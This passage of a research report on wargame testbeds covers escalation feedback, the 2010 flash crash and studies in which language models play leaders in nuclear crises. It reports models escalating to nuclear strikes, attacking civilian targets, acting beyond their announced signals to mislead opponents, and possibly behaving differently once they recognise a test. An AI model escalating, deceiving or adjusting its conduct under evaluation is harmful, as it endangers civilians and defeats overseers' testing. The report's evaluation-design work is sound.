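The numbers in the following example are invented for illustration. Both sides have the same *M*. An act of intensity 1 draws a reply of 0.6 in the same domain, which draws a reply of 0.36, and so on. The table shows the gain when researchers test one domain alone, two together or all three, at two strengths of coupling between each pair of domains.

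| Domains in the test | Gain with coupling of 0.15 | Gain with coupling of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Two | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Three | 0.90 | 1.10 |

With the stronger coupling, each domain and each pair of domains passes its test, but the full system is unstable. At a gain of 1.1 per reply, intensity grows tenfold in about 25 replies, or about 50 seconds if each reply takes two seconds. Smith notes that an arms race among three countries can similarly be unstable even when each pair is stable. Even thorough separate tests of a network defence, a jammer and an air defence can't rule out instability when the three operate together.

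Watching a single domain during a run can mislead in the same way. Suppose the exchange begins with jamming of intensity 1 and nothing else. At a gain of 1.1, total activity rises with every reply, but the jamming falls to 0.6, then 0.49, then 0.47, because much of the activity has moved into the other two domains. For the first few seconds, an electronic warfare officer watching only the jamming would see it weaken. It doesn't return to its starting level until the twelfth reply.

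The stable case can still be harmful. At a gain of 0.9, the total intensity of an exchange reaches ten times that of the first act before the exchange dies out, compared with two and a half times at a gain of 0.6.

### What the linear model leaves out

In the matrix model, doubling an act doubles the reply, but real systems often have thresholds. Red's air defence, for example, either fires a missile or doesn't. It holds fire when a drone is sixty kilometres away and shoots when one is twenty kilometres away, so its gain is zero for small provocations and very high for slightly larger ones. Researchers who measure gain only with small acts could wrongly conclude that such a system doesn't escalate.

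Weapons also run out, so an exchange with a gain of 1.1 can't keep growing once Blue has lost its last drone. This makes the model more useful for the start of an escalation than for its end. Fear, by contrast, may make a crew that has just lost two aircraft answer the next radar signal more forcefully than it would have an hour earlier, so *M* itself changes as the crisis goes on.

The most important omission is deliberate restraint. A leader can decide not to reply, which makes the gain at that step zero and ends the exchange. Smith quotes a similar criticism of Richardson's equations, that they include no decision to use force.

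For these reasons, the matrix is best used for the stretches between human decisions, when software and standing orders determine the replies. It can show whether escalation is likely to be explosive during those stretches, but it can't predict what a cabinet will do afterwards.

### Counting one cause twice

Misreading the other side can raise the gain. Suppose Blue's software starts from a 1% chance that Red is about to attack on a given night, and that jamming is nine times as likely on a night when Red is attacking as on any other night. If the software detects jamming, the odds of an attack rise from 1:99 to 9:99, which is a probability of about 8%.

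The software then detects an intrusion in the port's network, which is ten times more likely if there is an attack. If it treats the intrusion as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds of an attack by ten again, giving odds of 90 to 99, or a probability of about 48%.

But suppose the convoy is an innocent cause of both signals. When Red sends one, the warship jams to protect it and the spies watch the port to see how Blue reacts. Suppose also that the intrusion occurs on 90% of attack nights and on 80% of innocent nights with jamming. Once Blue knows about the jamming, the intrusion is only 1.125 times as likely on an attack night as on an innocent one, so it raises the probability of attack from about 8% to about 9%. If the software scales its reply to that probability, the mistake makes the reply about five times too strong.

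The same mistake can recur at every step, because each side's responses become the other side's evidence. Red puts its air defence into automatic mode because Blue disabled a server. Blue's software may count that as a third sign of attack, even though Red would probably have done it whether or not it was planning an attack. To catch this, a testbed should record both what each system did and the probability it assigned to an attack. Researchers can then rerun the night with the two signals an hour apart, or with one of them missing.

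These results depend heavily on the prior. With a prior of 0.1% instead of 1%, even the faulty calculation gives only about 8%. Nobody has good data for the prior, so researchers should test a range of values.

### The 2010 flash crash

The best-documented case of automated systems reacting to each other at high speed is the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account by the staffs of two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

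At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion in total. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This created a feedback loop, since any extra trading by other firms made the program sell faster. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

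At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. The exchange then restarted the market with an auction. Prices stabilised and began to recover, and by 3:08 they were nearly back to their level before the drop.

Using records of every E-mini trade, Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders behaved the same way during the crash as on the three days before. Together, they and the slower market makers never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the sale. The market could therefore collapse without the fast programs malfunctioning, and a test of their behaviour on an ordinary day would have shown nothing unusual.

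The pause worked in only one market. According to CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Accenture, Procter & Gamble and 3M, but orders moved to other venues and the shares kept falling. More than two minutes after the futures had begun to recover, Accenture traded at one cent. CME owns the exchange whose pause worked, so it had an interest in blaming the other venues. But the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee (2011), which reviewed the crash for the regulators, also told them to pay attention to the links between markets.

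A pause in one domain could fail in the same way. In the unstable example above, blocking all kinetic replies leaves two domains with a gain of 0.85, and the exchange dies out. But if the players replace their kinetic replies with cyber and electronic attacks of equal intensity, the gain returns to 1.1.

The committee thought the five-second pause "worked effectively" but doubted it would be long enough for a fall driven by news. It worried that short halts could follow one another, with only algorithms able to respond in between, and recommended considering a second, longer stage. It also reported that many trading programs had shut down until senior staff could review them, which left fewer buyers.

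That last detail shows one place where the analogy with war fails. Automated systems can crash a market by withdrawing, but in the strait everyone would be safer if they withdrew. A fall in share prices also attracts bargain hunters, and nothing similar happens when a country loses aircraft. Exchanges could cancel the most absurd trades afterwards, but military losses can't be reversed. Most importantly, nobody can halt two hostile states at once, and a side that pauses alone may worry that the other will use the time to attack.

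The crash is a single event, which limits what it can show even about markets. The pause came at the lowest price of the day, and nobody can rerun the afternoon without it to see whether buyers would have come back anyway. A testbed can run the same simulated crisis with and without a pause.

### What a pause changes

A pause can slow an exchange without making it more stable. If each reply in the unstable example takes a minute instead of two seconds, the exchange still grows tenfold, but in 25 minutes instead of 50 seconds. The extra time helps only if somebody uses it to choose a smaller reply. In the E-mini market, the pause gave buyers time to place orders, which changed the balance when trading resumed.

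Slower replies can even make an exchange less stable. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, studied a version of Richardson's equations in which both countries act on information that is out of date by a time *τ*. Writing *D* for *ab* − *kl*, they proved that an arms race that would otherwise settle down does so only if

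*τ* < (π / 4*D*) × [(*a* + *b*) − √((*a* + *b*)² − 4*D*)]

For example, if *a* and *b* are both 1 per minute and *k* and *l* are both 0.5, the limit is about 63 seconds. Beyond it, each side keeps building up after it should have stopped, then cuts back too far, and the swings grow. Faria and Martynyuk also found that the limit is a third of the one given in a 1978 paper on the same equations.

Their conclusion that peace is impossible beyond a certain reaction time is stronger than their mathematics supports. By their own analysis, the swings can settle into a steady cycle if hostility levels off as arsenals grow, and are likely to keep growing if hostility accelerates. The result also depends on their assumption that a country is late in noticing its own level of arms as well as its rival's. If it can see its own level at once and only its information about the rival is late, the original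 condition, *ab* greater than *kl*, is enough for stability whatever the delay.

Testbed designers could compare a pause that holds back only new attacks, letting orders to stand down through immediately, with one that holds back both. The second may be worse than no pause at all.

One side can also stabilise an exchange without the other's agreement. If each side has a gain of 1.1, their combined gain over a full round of act and reply is 1.21. If Blue alone cuts its gain to 0.9, the combined gain falls to 0.99 and the exchange slowly dies out. This assumes Red doesn't treat Blue's restraint as an opportunity.

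### Measuring loop gain

In a testbed, researchers can measure gain directly by running the crisis twice from the same moment with the same random draws and adding one small act to the second run, such as ten more seconds of jamming. The difference in the other side's next reply, divided by the size of the added act, gives one column of *M*. They repeat this for each domain, for larger acts and at higher alert levels, since the gain may change with all three. If a player is a language model that samples its answers, they need many pairs of runs to average out the randomness.

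This also deals with the problem Smith raised about the years before 1914. If Red's activity grows just as fast when the control team hides Blue's acts from Red, Red isn't responding to Blue.

Researchers can't rerun real conflicts, so they estimate gain from the timing of events. They often use a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events. The model's branching ratio is the average number of events that each event directly triggers, which is loop gain measured by the number of events rather than their size.

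*Parametric inference for the discretely observed multivariate Hawkes process* (2025) applies this method to terrorist attacks in two neighbouring regions, Khyber Pakhtunkhwa in Pakistan and Kabul–Nangarhar in Afghanistan. Each attack on the Pakistani side triggered an estimated 0.438 attacks on the Afghan side, and each attack on the Afghan side triggered an estimated 0.147 on the Pakistani side. These effects took about a month on average. The largest eigenvalue was 0.42, well below 1. The 0.438 estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 0.1 to 0.8. The attacks also weren't necessarily replies by opposing sides, so the example demonstrates the method but provides little evidence about how states respond to each other.

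Estimates from timing can also depend on the method. *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2012) estimated that the E-mini's branching ratio rose markedly between 1998 and 2010. According to *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), other researchers found that it had stayed constant, very close to 1. In a testbed, the first result would suggest that the system was becoming dangerous, and the second that it had been close to runaway escalation all along.

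*Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (Hardiman and Bouchaud, 2014) offers a simpler estimate based on how much events bunch together. Researchers count the events in many long windows of equal length and divide the variance of the counts by their mean. The result should be about 1/(1 − *n*)², where *n* is the branching ratio. A result of 1 means no feedback, 4 means a ratio of 0.5, and 100 means 0.9. With windows of a fixed length, the method also gave a rising ratio for the E-mini. But anything else that makes events bunch together, such as a night patrol that always leaves at two o'clock, will look like feedback.

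The estimates may still help to separate outside shocks from feedback. Filimonov and Sornette compared the crash of 6 May with a smaller one on 27 April. The branching ratio stayed constant as prices fell in April but not in May, which suggests that the April crash was caused by something outside the market.

Published military data cover the effects of attacks better than the other side's responses. Bernd Weissenberger of the NATO Modelling and Simulation Centre of Excellence used 9,775 cyber attacks from Locked Shields 2025, a large defence exercise, to model how an attacker's chance of success rises over time. A testbed could use the model to set realistic delays between the start of an intrusion and its effects. Weissenberger leaves escalation and human decisions to future work.

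### Thresholds, time and recovery

Loop gain describes how an exchange behaves, but a navy choosing between two rules of engagement will also want to know how often each one leads to serious escalation. The most direct measure is the share of runs that cross each threshold, such as the first act against a system on the other side's territory, the first destroyed aircraft or the first death. Each side has its own thresholds, so the control team needs to write a separate list for each before the runs begin. Disabling the server, for example, may be on Red's list and not on Blue's. Researchers should look for inadvertent escalation in runs where an act crosses a threshold on one list but not the other.

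Time to threshold determines whether a person could have intervened. Blue's duty officer needs three minutes to intervene. At two seconds per reply, a gain of only 1.026 produces a tenfold increase in that time, so a system with a gain barely above 1 can escalate too fast for the officer.

Many runs will never reach the threshold, and leaving them out can reverse a comparison between two rules. Suppose that when drones stop at forty kilometres, 5 runs in 100 end with a lost aircraft, after an average of one minute. When drones approach to twenty kilometres, 40 runs in 100 end that way, after an average of four minutes. The average times alone make the second rule look safer, even though it leads to a lost aircraft in eight times as many runs. Plotting the share of all runs that have crossed the threshold by each moment avoids this error. Medical researchers use the same method when some patients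 are still alive at the end of a trial.

Recovery after a false alarm needs a separate test. The control team gives Blue a false report of an attack, corrects it a minute later, and records how long both sides take to return to their earlier alert levels. A side may never return, since standing orders often specify in detail when to raise an alert but include little about when to lower it. In Richardson's terms, a side that never stands down has an *a* of zero, so *ab* can't be greater than *kl* and the exchange can't settle.

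Testbeds should measure equipment repair separately from standing down. Weissenberger, drawing on advice from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, models a damaged computer system as regaining about two-thirds of its functions quickly and then recovering more slowly. Blue's radar picture might recover this way while its drones stay at twenty kilometres all night.

### Why a single score is misleading

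Giving each act a number of points and adding them up into one escalation score assumes we know how acts in different domains compare in severity, which nobody has measured. Juan-Pablo Rivera and Kenneth Payne, who have each studied how language models behave in simulated crises, both put moves on a single numerical scale.

Suppose that a typical run ends with only three disabled servers under one rule and only one lost drone under another. If a lost drone counts as much as two disabled servers, the first rule is more escalatory, by three points to two, but if it counts as much as five, the second rule is more escalatory, by five to three. Which rule ranks as more escalatory therefore depends on the points assigned to each loss, even when the simulation's results are the same.

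Smith reports that estimates of Richardson's arms-race equations can be quite sensitive to the exchange rate used to compare two countries' military spending. Servers and drones are harder to compare because they have no market price, and Blue and Red may well value them differently.

Researchers should therefore report each domain separately. If one rule does better in all three, they don't need an exchange rate. If the results conflict, researchers can report the break-even point, which in this example is three servers to a drone, and leave officials to decide whether a drone should count for more or less than that.

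The largest eigenvalue of *M* avoids the problem. If researchers count servers in dozens instead of individually, the entry for kinetic replies to cyber acts becomes twelve times larger and the entry for cyber replies to kinetic acts becomes twelve times smaller. The two changes cancel out over a full round, so the eigenvalue stays the same. Researchers still need a consistent scale within each domain to say when one act of jamming is twice as large as another.

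## Choosing AI players and reading what they do

Loop gain and escalation rates depend on the particular set of players, and replacing one player may change both measures completely. Researchers therefore need to know how much of a player's behaviour comes from the program itself and how much from the way they set it up.

In the strait, scripted agents are enough for the drone patrol and the air defence. An agent trained by reinforcement learning is useful for finding weaknesses in a set of rules, but it learns whatever behaviour is rewarded. If sinking a ship earns points and avoiding conflict earns none, it will learn to sink ships, and its behaviour will reflect the researchers' scoring more than how Red would act. A prompted language model is the obvious choice to play the duty officer or Blue's cabinet, because nobody can list their options in advance. It can also play an AI adviser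 to either. Most of the recent evidence on how AI players escalate comes from language models.

### How a language model takes a turn

Suppose a language model plays Blue's duty officer. At 02:14 the testbed's software sends it a text describing its role, its goals, what has happened so far and what it can do. After the model replies and the adjudicator rules on its move, the software adds the result to the text for the next turn. The model has no other record of earlier turns. The testbed's designers choose what goes into each part of the text, and most of these choices can change the outcome.

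The role a model is given can change how readily it recommends escalation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put eight language models through 76 nuclear crises, asking for a single decision each time and varying which country the model was advising. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Part of that difference may be realistic, because countries have different nuclear doctrines, but a testbed that uses real country names will also import the models' assumptions about those countries. The role also determines how many people a model is playing. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game in which ChatGPT had to produce one unified Russian decision each turn, so the game could not show, for example, the navy disagreeing with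 the foreign ministry.

The goal in a prompt can be a single sentence. An officer ordered to watch the strait will probably read the same screen differently from one ordered to avoid a war. If the prompt sets no goal, the model has to supply its own.

What an AI player remembers depends on what the software keeps. If Red jammed the radar on two earlier nights and nothing came of it, but the prompt covers only the last ten minutes, the officer won't know about the earlier jamming. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, gave each player a record of its opponent's last five turns and a separate list of major betrayals, which were nuclear-level moves that went far beyond what the opponent had announced. Betrayals faded by about 15% a turn instead of dropping off the record, to imitate how people remember intense events. Payne had no matching list for unexpected restraint, so betrayals could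 influence a player for longer than restraint could.

The player then either picks from a menu or writes its own response. Menus make results easy to count, but they leave options out, and a model may favour an option because of its place on the list. When Jensen and colleagues offered Llama two answers to questions about arms control, it chose the second 65% of the time. They shuffled the order on every run to cancel this out. Free text, as in the open-ended games of *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), avoids the problem, but somebody then has to decide what a response such as "increase readiness along the coast" means.

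The adjudicator is often another language model, which can cause escalation by itself. If the officer orders a radio warning and the adjudicator writes that Blue's forces confronted the convoy, Red will respond to a confrontation. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists "escalation-through-adjudication" among five ways such games fail, and points out that a model's wording determines both what a player attempts and what counts as having happened in the game. Researchers can check for this by saving each player's original order with the adjudicator's account and having a second adjudicator redo a sample.

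### Eight nations and fourteen days

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each run, copies of one language model played eight invented nations that dealt with each other for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation wrote up to 250 words of private reasoning, chose up to three actions from 27 options, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and could send any number of messages. A separate model, always GPT-3.5, summarised the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three opening situations: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. They scored each action, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

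All five models showed some form of escalation, and most escalated even from the neutral opening. The escalations were sudden and hard to predict. Nations tended to build up arms against each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are several generations old, so their escalation rates are only of historical interest. Researchers still use the design.

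Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reused it to see how easily they could reduce the escalation. They ran each condition ten times, using one small model, Mistral-7B, and the neutral opening. Among other things, they varied temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 cut the mean score from 6.37 to 3.96, and lowering it to 0.01 cut the score to 3.33.

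They also changed the instructions while keeping the temperature at 1. Asking the model to use its private reasoning to consider de-escalation lowered the mean to 2.76, and asking it to balance its objectives against unwanted reactions lowered it to 4.61. Adding a short summary of research on escalation reduced the mean by only 8%. In this model, at least, telling a player what to think about had much more effect than giving it information.

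Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but they tested only one model and one opening, in which no nation had attacked another. That is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. Even in the best conditions, scores rose over the 14 days, reaching about 6.5 on the last day with the de-escalation prompt. The scoring also did not measure whether a nation had achieved its aims, so a nation that let its neighbours do whatever they wanted would have looked ideal.

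Adding fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 cut the main measurement by more than half, so researchers building testbeds should publish their exact prompts and vary the wording. Low temperature makes runs more alike, which is a drawback when the aim is to find rare paths to escalation.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

Payne's game is more detailed and uses newer models. In 21 games totalling 329 turns, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash led each of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against itself. Alpha had the larger and more accurate nuclear arsenal, while Beta had the larger army and a leader described in the prompt as unpredictable.

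Each turn had three steps. The model assessed the situation, its opponent and its own judgement, then forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention, called the signal, and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options: eight concessions, a return to the starting positions, eleven non-nuclear steps and ten nuclear ones. Payne gave each option a value between −95 and 1,000, which the players could not see. The side that chose the higher-valued option gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game outright.

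The table leaves games that a model played against itself out of the wins but includes them in the percentages.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Reached the tactical nuclear level | Reached strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |
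| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne describes the tactical column as actual use of nuclear weapons, but the column counts every move valued at 450 or more. Two of those moves, at 850 and 950, are threats to use strategic weapons. A game can therefore count as nuclear use when a player has only made a threat.

At least one player reached this level in 95% of games, but only a small share of moves did. A game had two players and lasted about 16 turns on average, and a single move at this level was enough for the game to count. Payne's analysis of how opponents reacted covers 28 such moves, leaving out any on a game's last turn. Last turns could add at most 42, so these moves made up between 4% and 11% of roughly 650. Jensen and colleagues, whose eight models also included GPT-5.2, found nuclear use in under 2% of single answers. The two results are closer than they look,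 because if each of 31 moves in a game had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear, nearly half of all games would include one.

#### Wars that nobody chose

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars came from a rule in the simulator. Whenever a player chose a nuclear-level move, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a move one to three rungs higher, to represent miscommunication or technical failure. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning (950) in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes (725) in another, and the rule raised both to all-out war (1,000). Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war, on turn 4 of a scenario whose prompt warned of an imminent enemy first strike.

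In *Shall we play a game?*, an online summary of the tournament, Payne (2026) also says that all-out war happened "a couple of times by accident, just once as a deliberate choice". Yet several footnotes in the full paper describe GPT-5.2 as having chosen it. This mistake is easy to make if the log shows only the move that took effect, so a testbed should save the player's choice separately. The accident rule could also only make moves more severe, whereas in a real crisis an order might fail to arrive.

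#### The effect of deadlines

GPT-5.2 changed the most when a game had a deadline. Its median highest move per game rose from 175 (deploying tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900. In a contest over mineral deposits, it used a tactical nuclear weapon on the last turn, reasoning that "there is no future turn to recover".

But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. The scenarios without deadlines concerned an alliance or a rising power. Four scenarios had deadlines. In the first-strike scenario, failure to act first meant certain destruction, and in another, a regime facing overthrow was told that "all options must be considered". Payne concedes that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

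The mineral contest is probably the best evidence for a real deadline effect, because its text does not hint at nuclear weapons, although it says that the winner takes everything. Payne also mentions early rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back, but those rounds are not among the 21 games. Playing every scenario with and without a deadline would show whether the effect is real.

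#### The unused concessions

No player chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest move they made was a return to the starting positions, which they chose 45 times. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

A simpler explanation is that the rules gave a player that understood the scoring little reason to concede. Choosing a lower rung than the opponent lost territory, and the only benefit was somewhat lower military losses. The game had no treaties to sign and gave no credit for lives saved. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether these models would advise a real government to compromise.

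### Players that found a way out

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected similar results but did not get them at first. Their AI players led Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed neighbours with a long-standing border dispute. The players wrote their own moves and set their own aims. In the first version of the game, they avoided war, though there were nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

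League and Dawson suggest that escalation depends on the game's objectives, not the model's disposition. They ran each version only a few times and say they cannot rule out other explanations. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, having no set goals and no menu, so comparing the two studies cannot show which difference mattered. Their last two versions are easier to compare because, as they describe it, the change was to Red's instructions. If the result holds up over more runs, one instruction is enough to make a crisis that would have ended peacefully escalate to nuclear use.

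Researchers would then always have to report a model's escalation rate together with the instructions it was given. The escalation would still not be an artefact of the game, because real governments also tell their forces to win disputes, and a military that used a language model for planning would give it some objective.

### Four explanations and how to separate them

One explanation is the text that models learn from. In a War on the Rocks essay that League and Dawson quote, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argue that this text is "heavily skewed toward coercive strategies" and contains relatively little reasoning about de-escalation. That is plausible, since strategists have written a lot about nuclear threats and historians write more about crises than about quietly settled disputes.

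Another is the training method. After learning from text, most models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Payne thinks this may explain GPT-5.2's restraint in games without a deadline, but notes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove it. Elbaum and Panter point out that the most escalatory model in the 2024 experiment, GPT-4-Base, was the only one without RLHF. GPT-4-Base also received a shorter prompt that left out the history of past actions, which could have affected the comparison, but Rivera and colleagues checked changes of this kind and found no significant effect.

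The remaining two explanations are the game's objectives, as League and Dawson suggest, and the design of its menu of options. A third of the options in Payne's game were nuclear, which alone may have suggested to the players what kind of game they were in.

#### Evidence from a simpler game

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) provides better-controlled evidence on objectives and deadlines. Four models played 320 games in which each side could only attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for a player were attacking a peaceful opponent, mutual peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the opponent attacked.

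When two players did not know how long the game would last, 65% of games ended in war. The share was 81.3% with three players and 42.5% when two players could exchange public messages. When two players knew there would be exactly ten rounds, 100% of games ended in war.

Chupilkin avoided the problem with Payne's deadlines by changing only what the players knew about the ending. But a known ending seems to have worked differently in the two studies. Three-quarters of the wars in Chupilkin's ten-round games began in the first round. Players often reasoned that they would gain by attacking in the last round, so peace would fail in the round before it, and so on back to the start. In Payne's tournament, half of the games with a deadline ended within two turns of it. A known ending can evidently lead players to attack earlier or to gamble at the last minute, depending on what the game rewards.

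The models' apparent aggressiveness did not carry over from one game to the other. In Chupilkin's game, GPT-5 was the most warlike, with war in 96.3% of its games, and Anthropic's Sonnet was the least, with 32.5%. In Payne's games without a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4 won by escalating and GPT-5.2 was by far the most restrained. The model versions differ, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but they are a good reason to distrust any claim that one company's models are especially aggressive.

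Even so, objectives cannot explain everything. In Payne's alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini reached a strategic nuclear threat in a 16-turn game. GPT-5.2 played the same scenario against itself for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Only the players changed between the two games, with the rules, menu and stakes held constant. Each result comes from a single game, but the difference is very large.

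#### Evidence on menus

Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of a menu by adding "None of the above" to a sample of their questions and letting the models propose something else. The models chose this option in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and in 28 of 72 about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

In 28 of these 40 cases, at least one of two expert reviewers judged that the proposal matched the answer the model usually gave from the menu. Of the other 12 proposals, eight were more restrained or cooperative than the usual menu answer and four were more forceful. So the menu changes some answers, but this test provides no evidence that it is the main cause of escalation. The test covered only single decisions, but a small effect on every turn could add up over a long game.

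#### Experiments that would tell them apart

Each explanation predicts that changing a different thing will reduce escalation.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Train a copy of one model further on histories of crises that ended peacefully, then replay the same games | The copy escalates less, with no change to the game |
| Training method | Compare one model before and after RLHF, with identical prompts | The two versions escalate at different rates |
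| Objectives | Play with and without an instruction to win, and with scoring that rewards an agreement | Escalation follows the instruction or the scoring |
| Menu | Offer the original menu, one with more peaceful options, and free text | Escalation changes while the goal stays the same |

The causes may also interact. A menu full of nuclear options might strongly affect a player ordered to win but have no effect on one with no goal. The most useful experiment would therefore test players with and without a goal, each with a menu and with free text, while keeping the model, scenario and adjudicator the same. These four combinations would cover both differences that League and Dawson identify between their game and Payne's.

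One game per combination would not be enough. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of the escalation questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. That share ranged from 13% for Gemini to 42% for DeepSeek. Payne's tournament seldom repeated a pairing in the same scenario, so some of its most striking contrasts may be due to chance.

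### Signals, reasons and targets

Separating signals from actions lets researchers see when a player misleads its opponent. Payne reports that Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but went beyond them in 70% of cases at middle levels. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it.

The scale may exaggerate the pattern. In Payne's overall figures, an action matches a signal if the two are within 50 points. The lower rungs of the ladder are close together, so a player could announce limited air strikes (60), launch an all-out conventional war (100) and still count as honest. Between 175 and 950, neighbouring rungs are at least 75 points apart, so only the exact move counts as a match. If Payne used the same rule to compare levels, any player would look more reliable at the bottom of the ladder than in the middle. Counting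 rungs instead of points would show how much of the pattern remains.

Researchers also disagree about how to treat the reasons that models write down. Payne calls the models' strategic assessments "direct observation", while Chupilkin treats them as text generated under instructions, not as access to a mental state. Payne argues that each model wrote its assessment and forecast before it chose a move, and that the software passed that text to the decision step. This shows that the reasoning could have influenced the choice, but not that it did. Researchers could test this directly by replacing the forecast with a different one, such as "the opponent will back down", and checking whether the move changes.

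The reasons a model gives may also repeat the prompt. Gemini often described unpredictability as a tool, which Payne compares to the "madman theory" associated with President Nixon, but the prompt had already described Beta's leader as unpredictable. Payne replies that every model played both sides and behaved consistently across them, which partly answers the objection. Giving Beta a cautious leader in half of the games would answer it better.

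A ladder of moves can also miss changes in who gets hurt. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 crisis simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 and examined the targets they chose. All three models attacked civilian objects, violating the laws-of-war rule that attackers must distinguish civilian from military targets. Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90.

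The study also gave targets a simulated civilian casualty value, and the mean rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. The models therefore became more tolerant of civilian harm as the crisis went on. Two strikes on the same rung can differ greatly in how much they harm civilians, so a testbed should record the target as well as the type of move. In the strait, disabling the port's logistics server might stop both naval supplies and food imports, but a score for "cyber attack" would not show the harm to civilians.

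### Recognising a test

A language model may detect that it is in an exercise from strong clues such as countries called Alpha and Beta, numbered turns and a fixed menu of moves. It might then escalate more freely because nobody can get hurt, or hold back because examiners will probably read its answers. Either reaction would make the testbed a poor guide to how the model would advise a real headquarters.

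Rivera and colleagues told their players that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation, but a model can still guess that it is in one. Payne's tournament had no condition that measured the effect of such a guess. System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, sometimes cover whether a model recognises tests in general. A recognition rate from coding or chat tasks would not necessarily apply to a wargame, so testbed builders need to measure it in their own scenarios.

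Researchers could present the same events with a statement that this is a simulation, with no such statement, and as realistic message traffic. They could then compare the models' moves and search their private reasoning for remarks about games or tests. Finding no such remarks would be weak evidence that a model had not recognised the test, because it may do so without writing it down. A difference in the moves would be stronger evidence that the presentation affected the model's behaviour, provided that all three versions contained the same facts.

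These results are also limited by the age of the models, and no public rerun of Payne's tournament on newer ones has been found so far. The closest is the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, which includes later versions of Claude and Gemini as well as GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use in that benchmark, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 reached the tactical nuclear level in 86% of its games in Payne's tournament. The difference might be due to the change of version, the switch from long games to single questions, or Payne's scoring.

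Payne has put the code and results online, so another team could run the same games with current models. That team should also run the original three models if they are still available, because otherwise a difference in results could come from a small change in its set-up.

### Few cyber moves and no jamming

These games cover only a small part of a conflict like the one in the strait. Payne's 30 options include no cyber or electronic attack. Jensen and colleagues offered five answers on escalation, all about force or the threat of force. Chupilkin's players could only attack or do nothing. Rivera and colleagues included a cyberattack as a move and as an opening situation, but players could target only a whole country, not a port server or a radar network.

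The results therefore provide almost no evidence about cross-domain coupling. Rivera and colleagues have released their data, which might allow one rough estimate of how much more often a nation takes military action on the day after a cyberattack than on other days. But that estimate would apply to simulated governments that make decisions once a day, whereas Blue's network defence acts within a minute.

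Adding the missing moves to a ladder like Payne's would bring back the exchange-rate problem. Designers would have to guess how jamming compares with sanctions, and the scoring would turn each guess into territory won or lost.

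## Representing an adversary's AI

The researchers used whichever models they had available as the red players in these games. That is enough for studying how language models escalate, but a navy choosing a rule for the strait needs a red player that behaves like its actual opponent. The adversary model is the part of a testbed that represents an opponent's goals, decision process and machines, and its builders have usually seen very little of any of them.

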